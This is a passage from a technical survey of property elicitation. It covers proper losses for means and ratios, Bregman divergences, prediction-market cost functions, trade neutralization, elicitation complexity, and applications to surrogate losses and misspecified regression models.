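Such families can be used to turn a proper loss for whole distributions into a proper loss for a mean. The designer converts each report r into a distribution p̂(r) with that mean and applies the original loss to p̂(r). The choice of p̂ matters, as it did in the proof of the theorem. Suppose there are three outcomes, the report is the probability of the first, and the loss is Brier's. If p̂(r) = (r, 1 − r, 0), a forecaster with belief (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) does best by reporting 0.5, although the true belief is 0.2. The same forecaster does best by reporting 0.2 if p̂(r) = (r, (1 − r)/2, (1 − r)/2). This second p̂(r) has the smallest sum of squared probabilities of any distribution that gives the first outcome probability r, so these distributions form a generalized exponential family. Frongillo shows that the choices of p̂ that work are always families of this kind, and that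 every proper loss for a mean can arise this way from a suitable loss for distributions.

A market maker can run the 45-contract tournament market inside a market on all 3,628,800 rankings by treating a contract on "A above B" as one share in every ranking that puts A above B. The ranking prices then always form a distribution in a generalized exponential family. If the larger market uses logarithmic loss, the family is an ordinary exponential family, and the smaller market's cost function is C(θ) = log Σ exp(θ·φ(ω)), summed over the rankings ω.

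Frongillo thus obtains a four-way equivalence, but the links need different conditions. All of them assume a convex set of distributions, and on the interior of the report space the link between losses and divergences needs nothing more. Connecting either of these to markets requires f to have no kinks in the interior and to be lower semicontinuous, meaning that its value at a point never exceeds the limit of its values nearby. The links to exponential families require both f and F to be lower semicontinuous and the random variables to have finite expectations. Converting losses for distributions into losses for means also requires that, for each interior mean, F attain its minimum over the distributions with that mean.

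### Markets for other statistics

Hanson's payment rule works with any proper loss, including losses for medians and other nonlinear properties. In *An Axiomatic Study of Scoring Rule Markets* (2017), Frongillo and Waggoner asked which of the resulting mechanisms should count as markets. They required that traders do best by revealing their true belief about the property and that nobody gain by splitting one trade into several. They proved that any mechanism meeting both requirements must pay traders the drop in a proper loss. *An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets* (2023) used this theorem to connect prediction markets with constant-function market makers, which trade assets under a fixed formula.

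These mechanisms never offer a sure profit. If moving the forecast from r to r′ gained money under every outcome, r would have a higher expected loss than r′ under every belief, so it could never be an honest report. Frongillo and Waggoner's axiom of *trade neutralization* is stronger. It requires that a trader can always sell an earlier purchase for a fixed amount of cash that exceeds the purchase's worst possible payoff.

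Under squared loss for a mean, a trader who moves the forecast from −1 to 1 receives (ω + 1)² − (ω − 1)² = 4ω. If the forecast later stands at 3, moving it to 1 pays 8 − 4ω, so the two trades together pay 8 whatever the outcome. A market for a median does not let traders remove their exposure to the outcome in this way. Under absolute loss, a trader who moves the forecast from 0 to 1 loses 1 if the outcome is −5. Suppose others then move the forecast to −5. No further trade can make money if the outcome is −5, because the forecast is already perfect in that case, so the trader cannot improve on a worst-case loss of 1. The conference version of *An Axiomatic Study of Scoring Rule Markets* (2018) proves that every market for a median or other quantile has this defect.

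When outcomes are unbounded, as with inches of rain, a market for the mean exposes the market maker to unlimited losses, whatever the loss function. A market for the median can keep losses bounded, because the market maker can use an increasing function to map all reports and outcomes into the interval from 0 to 1 and apply absolute loss to the mapped values.

The main theorem shows that, with finitely many outcomes, trade neutralization holds only for cost-function markets in which the price of any bundle on offer stays below its highest possible payoff. These markets are slightly more general than standard cost-function markets because the market maker may restrict trade sizes, for instance to whole numbers of shares. A market in which traders can always sell for cash must therefore forecast expectations, or a discretized version of them.

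A weaker axiom, *weak neutralization*, requires only that a trader can always improve their worst case. Frongillo and Waggoner show that markets for ratios of expectations satisfy this axiom but violate trade neutralization. These markets therefore also violate the stronger axiom that traders can sell a whole portfolio for cash at once. In their ratio market, traders pay for one security with units of another. Someone who gives c units of b for one unit of d shows they believe E[d]/E[b] is above c. For the regression slope, d pays xy and b pays x². If the trader later sells d for c′ units of b, they are left with c′ − c units of b, whose value still depends on the data.

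## Later extensions and uses, 2013 to 2026

The 2012 theorem provided much of the unified result that Gneiting had called for in 2011, but it still assumed some smoothness. Frongillo removed that assumption in his dissertation. In *Vector-Valued Property Elicitation* (2015), Frongillo and Kash then gave a general theorem for expectations and extended it to ratios of expectations. They present the theorem for expectations as the solution to the unification problem.

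### Dropping the smoothness assumption

Theorem 3.23 of the dissertation has the same form as the 2012 theorem, with a subgradient s(r) in place of the gradient:

ℓ(r, ω) = −f(r) − s(r)·(φ(ω) − r) + h(ω).

If f has a kink at r, the designer can use any slope between those on either side, and the loss may jump there. For example, the slope of f(r) = |r| + r²/2 jumps from −1 to 1 at r = 0. With h = 0, the expected loss of a forecaster whose mean is μ is r²/2 − μ(r − 1) for a negative report r and r²/2 − μ(r + 1) for a positive one, so it jumps by 2μ at zero. If μ = 0, both formulas give r²/2, which has zero slope at the honest report, r = 0.

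Frongillo shows that this flatness follows from properness. In one dimension, reporting r + x when the honest report is r raises the expected loss by x times the difference between the slope of f at r + x and its average slope between r and r + x. As x shrinks to zero from above, both slopes approach the right-hand slope of f at r, so the extra loss shrinks faster than x. Every proper loss has a convex function on the space of distributions. The proof applies this argument to that function, then transfers the conclusion to reports. The transfer works because Γ is linear, so when a belief moves along a straight line, the honest report does too.

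The theorem covers only reports in the *relative interior* of the report space, which is the interior within the smallest flat space that contains it. Frongillo gives a counterexample at the boundary. In a weather version of it, the outcomes are a dry day, ordinary rain and a thunderstorm, and the forecaster reports the probability r of rain of either kind. The loss is squared loss, plus a penalty of 1 if the forecaster reported exactly 0 and a thunderstorm follows. This loss is strictly proper, because a forecaster who honestly reports 0 is certain of no thunderstorm and expects no penalty, and for everyone else the penalty can only make a report of 0 less attractive. But in the theorem's formula, a loss can distinguish thunderstorms from ordinary rain only through h(ω), which is the same for every report, so this loss doesn't fit the formula because it distinguishes them only at r = 0.

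The same fine would not work at an interior report such as 0.3, because some forecasters who believe the correct value is 0.3 also expect thunderstorms, and they could avoid the fine by reporting 0.3001.

The dissertation's theorem also assumes that the set of possible beliefs is convex, so that any mixture of two beliefs is another possible belief. If a supervisor knew that every forecaster's belief was a normal distribution, absolute loss would elicit the mean even though it is not a Bregman divergence, because a normal distribution's mean is also its median. Restricting beliefs does not allow additional kinds of loss when the forecaster reports an entire distribution. Frongillo and Kash (2012) prove in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* that any loss that is proper on a non-convex set of distributions extends to one that is proper on all their mixtures.

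### Ratios of expectations

Let X(ω) be a vector and Z(ω) a positive number, and let Γ(p) = E_p[X]/E_p[Z]. For any convex f, the loss

ℓ(r, ω) = −Z·f(r) − ∇f(r)·(X − rZ)

is proper for this ratio. Its expectation is −E_p[Z] times the height at Γ(p) of the tangent plane drawn at r, so Savage's argument applies as before. A wrong report adds E_p[Z]·D_f(Γ(p), r) to the expected loss. Setting Z = 1 recovers the formula for expectations.

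The slope in linear regression, E[xy]/E[x²], is a ratio of this kind, although no share market can forecast it. Taking f(r) = r² gives the loss r²x² − 2rxy. This is the usual squared residual (y − rx)² minus y², and y² does not depend on the report r.

Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) contains this formula for a single ratio, along with a converse under smoothness conditions. In one of its examples, a supervisor grades rainfall forecasts by squared relative error, (r − ω)²/r². This loss comes from f(r) = 1/r with X = ω² and Z = ω, so it elicits E[ω²]/E[ω] rather than the mean. A forecaster who thinks one inch and three inches are equally likely should report 5/2 = 2.5 inches, although the mean is 2.

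### Cross terms between coordinates

A supervisor who asks for two means can use a nonseparable loss, which has a cross term. Frongillo and Kash asked which other vectors of properties have nonseparable losses. They showed that ratios of expectations do, and conjectured that expectations and ratios of expectations are the only such properties, up to link functions.

Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, answered part of the question. They use *identification functions*. An identification function V(r, ω) has expectation zero under p exactly when r = Γ(p). For a mean, V can be r − φ(ω). For the α-quantile, V can be 1 − α if ω ≤ r and −α otherwise. Building on a result of Osband's, they prove that under regularity conditions the gradient of the expected loss has the form

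Λ(r)·E_p[V(r, ω)],

where the matrix Λ(r) depends on the report but not on the distribution. Its off-diagonal entries create any interaction between the coordinates.

Second derivatives do not depend on the order of differentiation, which limits what Λ can be. At the honest report, E_p[V] is zero, so the matrix of second derivatives is Λ times the derivative of E_p[V] with respect to r. For a pair of means, ratios or quantiles, that derivative is a diagonal matrix. If its diagonal entries are k₁ and k₂, symmetry requires Λ₁₂k₂ = Λ₂₁k₁.

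| Pair of properties | k₁ and k₂ | Cross terms |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Both 1 | Possible |
| Ratios with the same denominator | Both E[Z] | Possible |
| Ratios with different denominators | E[Z₁] and E[Z₂] | Impossible |
| Quantiles | Probability densities at the two quantiles | Impossible |

For two quantiles, distributions that agree on both quantiles can have very different densities at those points. Since Λ is the same for all of them, the equation can hold only if Λ₁₂ and Λ₂₁ are zero. The same reasoning applies to different denominators, provided their expectations can vary independently. With means or a shared denominator, k₁ always equals k₂, and Λ only has to be symmetric.

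Fissler and Ziegel conclude that vectors of different quantiles, or of expectiles (asymmetric relatives of the mean), have only separable losses, which confirms the conjecture for those vectors. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) restates the result and notes the exception for ratios with a shared denominator.

### Which properties are elicitable

Variance is not elicitable by itself. Suppose some loss elicited it. A quantity that is certainly 0 and one that is certainly 1 both have variance 0, so a report of 0 would minimize the expected loss for each. The same report would then minimize the expected loss under an even mixture of the two, but the variance of that mixture is 1/4.

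The argument applies to any property. If two distributions have the same honest report, every mixture of them must have it too. The *level sets* of an elicitable property, the sets of distributions with the same value, must therefore be convex, a condition that goes back to Osband. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham showed that convex level sets are also sufficient for continuous properties with a single value, under a further regularity condition. They are not sufficient in general. Frongillo and Kash (2015), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, give the mode as an example of a property that has convex level sets but is not elicitable.

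In his dissertation, Frongillo used a stronger condition for vector-valued properties, which requires every level set to be *convex maximal*. A level set is convex maximal if it contains every possible distribution in some flat space, such as a line or plane. Every linear property meets this condition, but Frongillo and Kash proved that a property can meet it and still not be elicitable.

Lines that twist around each other show how it can fail. Let u, v and w be the expectations of three quantities, each of which can be positive or negative, and define the report (r₁, r₂) by

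u = r₁ − w·r₂ and v = r₂ + w·r₁.

For each report, these equations describe a straight line in the space of (u, v, w). The derivative of the identification function is now the matrix [[1, −w], [w, 1]]. At every point on the line, its product with Λ must be symmetric and have no negative diagonal entries. At w = 0, Λ must therefore be symmetric, and neither Λ₁₁ nor Λ₂₂ can be negative. At any other w, symmetry also requires Λ₂₂ = −Λ₁₁. Since neither is negative, both must be zero. The off-diagonal entries must also be zero, because an honest report has to minimize the expected loss. A smooth proper loss for this property therefore cannot depend on the report.

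### Adding a second number

Although variance alone is not elicitable, the theorem provides many losses for the mean and variance together. Start with the first two moments, m₁ and m₂, and the strictly convex function f(m₁, m₂) = exp(m₁² − m₂). Write m for the mean and v = m₂ − m₁² for the variance. Then f = e^(−v) and its gradient is e^(−v)·(2m, −1). If the outcome is y, then φ(y) = (y, y²), and the tangent-plane formula gives

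−e^(−v) − e^(−v)·[2m(y − m) − (y² − v − m²)] = e^(−v)·[(y − m)² − v − 1].

Frongillo, Kash and Becker (2016) use this loss as their example in *Open Problem*. A direct calculation shows that reporting the true mean and variance minimizes the expected loss. If these are μ and σ², the expected loss is e^(−v)·[σ² + (m − μ)² − v − 1]. The best m is μ whatever v is. With m = μ, the derivative in v is e^(−v)·(v − σ²), so the best v is σ². A forecaster who reports a wrong mean does best by reporting a larger variance, σ² + (m − μ)².

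The same construction works if any strictly proper loss ℓ(r, ω) replaces the squared error:

e^(−a)·[ℓ(r, ω) − a − 1].

The best r is unchanged, and the best a is its expected loss. Frongillo and Kash call this minimum expected loss the *Bayes risk*, which for squared loss is the variance.

Another Bayes risk, the *expected shortfall*, matters in financial regulation. At the 95% level, it is a portfolio's average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Like variance, it is not elicitable alone. It is the minimum over q of the expectation of q + max(y − q, 0)/0.05, where y is the amount lost. The minimizing q is the 95th percentile of the loss, known as the *value at risk*. The exponential formula therefore elicits the two numbers together, provided the percentile is unique and the mean is finite. Fissler and Ziegel proved that this pair is elicitable, which refuted a proposition in Osband's dissertation.

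These examples raise the question of how many numbers a forecaster must report for someone to compute a given statistic. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham introduced this count in 2008 as the statistic's *elicitation complexity*. The squared mean has complexity 1, even though its level sets are not convex, because a forecaster can report the mean and the recipient can square it.

Frongillo and Kash point out that the definition needs a restriction, because a single real number can encode an entire distribution on the real line. A forecaster could report the code, and the recipient could decode it, apply a proper loss for whole distributions and compute any statistic. Every property would then have complexity 1. Frongillo and Kash exclude such encodings by requiring the reported property to have an identification function, which makes its level sets flat.

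With that restriction, variance has complexity 2. Outcomes of −1, 0 and 1 show why one number is not enough. Each distribution is then a point (m₁, m₂) in a triangle, where m₁ is the mean and m₂ is the mean of the squared outcome. The distributions with variance c lie on the parabola m₂ = m₁² + c. If a single number has an identification function, the distributions that share a value of it form a straight segment, and no segment lies on a parabola. Some distributions with the same report would therefore have different variances.

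Complexity also depends on how many outcomes the loss can use. If the loss can use two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, from the same distribution, one reported number is enough to elicit the variance. The variance is the expectation of (y₁ − y₂)²/2, so squared loss between the report and (y₁ − y₂)²/2 elicits it.

In 2016, Frongillo and colleagues posed three open problems: which vector properties are elicitable, which losses elicit a given property, and which properties have each level of complexity. They considered the first two well understood only for expectations, ratios of expectations, and single-number properties. Frongillo and Waggoner (2024) likewise name whole distributions and single-number properties as the settings with general characterizations.

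### Uses in machine learning and statistics

Some later papers cite the 2012 theorem only as background. Steinwart, Pasin and colleagues (2014), for instance, cite it in their work on elicitability as a more general treatment of linear properties. Other papers use the theorem, but mostly the easy direction, that Bregman divergences are proper.

Agarwal and Agarwal (2015), in *On Consistent Surrogate Risk Minimization and Property Elicitation*, use the theorem to design losses for training classifiers. A classifier chooses from a finite list of predictions, and minimizing its errors directly is often too hard. Algorithms instead minimize a more convenient *surrogate loss* over vectors of real numbers and convert the result into a prediction. Agarwal and Agarwal show that a strictly proper loss is a valid surrogate if the property it elicits contains enough information to choose the best prediction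 and a continuity condition holds, which ensures that near-correct estimates lead to near-optimal predictions.

Suppose, for example, that a search engine must rank 10 documents, each with an integer relevance y from 0 to 3. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations, so estimating the full distribution would require more than a million numbers. A common measure of ranking quality, discounted cumulative gain, gives each document a value of 2^y − 1 and counts documents near the top more heavily. The best ranking sorts the documents by their expected values, so 10 expectations are enough. A document with a 30% chance of relevance 3, and otherwise 0, has an expected value of 0.3 × 7 = 2.1. It should rank above a document certain to have relevance 1, whose value is 1, even though its average relevance is only 0.9. Any strictly convex function f of these 10 expectations gives a valid surrogate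 loss, and squared loss is the simplest choice.

Agarwal and Agarwal also studied algorithms that predict one of n ordered categories, with absolute error as the target loss. They found that any linear property that determines the best prediction needs at least n − 2 numbers, whereas the median needs only one. Their statement of the 2012 theorem omits the term that depends only on the outcome, which makes its converse too strong as written. But their surrogate losses do not rely on the converse.

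Hu and Kash use the 2012 paper's lemma that quadratic losses are strictly proper, and study what happens when a model cannot fit the truth. Suppose a model assumes that a hill station always gets twice as much rain on average as a valley station. The true means are 3 inches and 1 inch. If the model's estimate for the valley is θ, a weighted squared loss is

c₁(θ − 1)² + c₂(2θ − 3)²,

which is smallest at θ = (c₁ + 6c₂)/(c₁ + 4c₂). Equal weights give 1.4 inches for the valley and a total of 4.2 inches for the two stations, compared with a true total of 4. Making c₁ four times c₂ gives a total of 3.75. Making it twice c₂ gives exactly 4. If the model could fit both means, all of these weights would produce the same correct estimate.

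In this example, the estimated total falls steadily as c₁ grows. Hu and Kash prove that increasing a single weight always moves a target in one direction or leaves it constant if the model and the target are linear and the best-fitting values move along a straight line as the weight changes. They assume the straight-line condition because they do not know whether it follows from the model's linearity.
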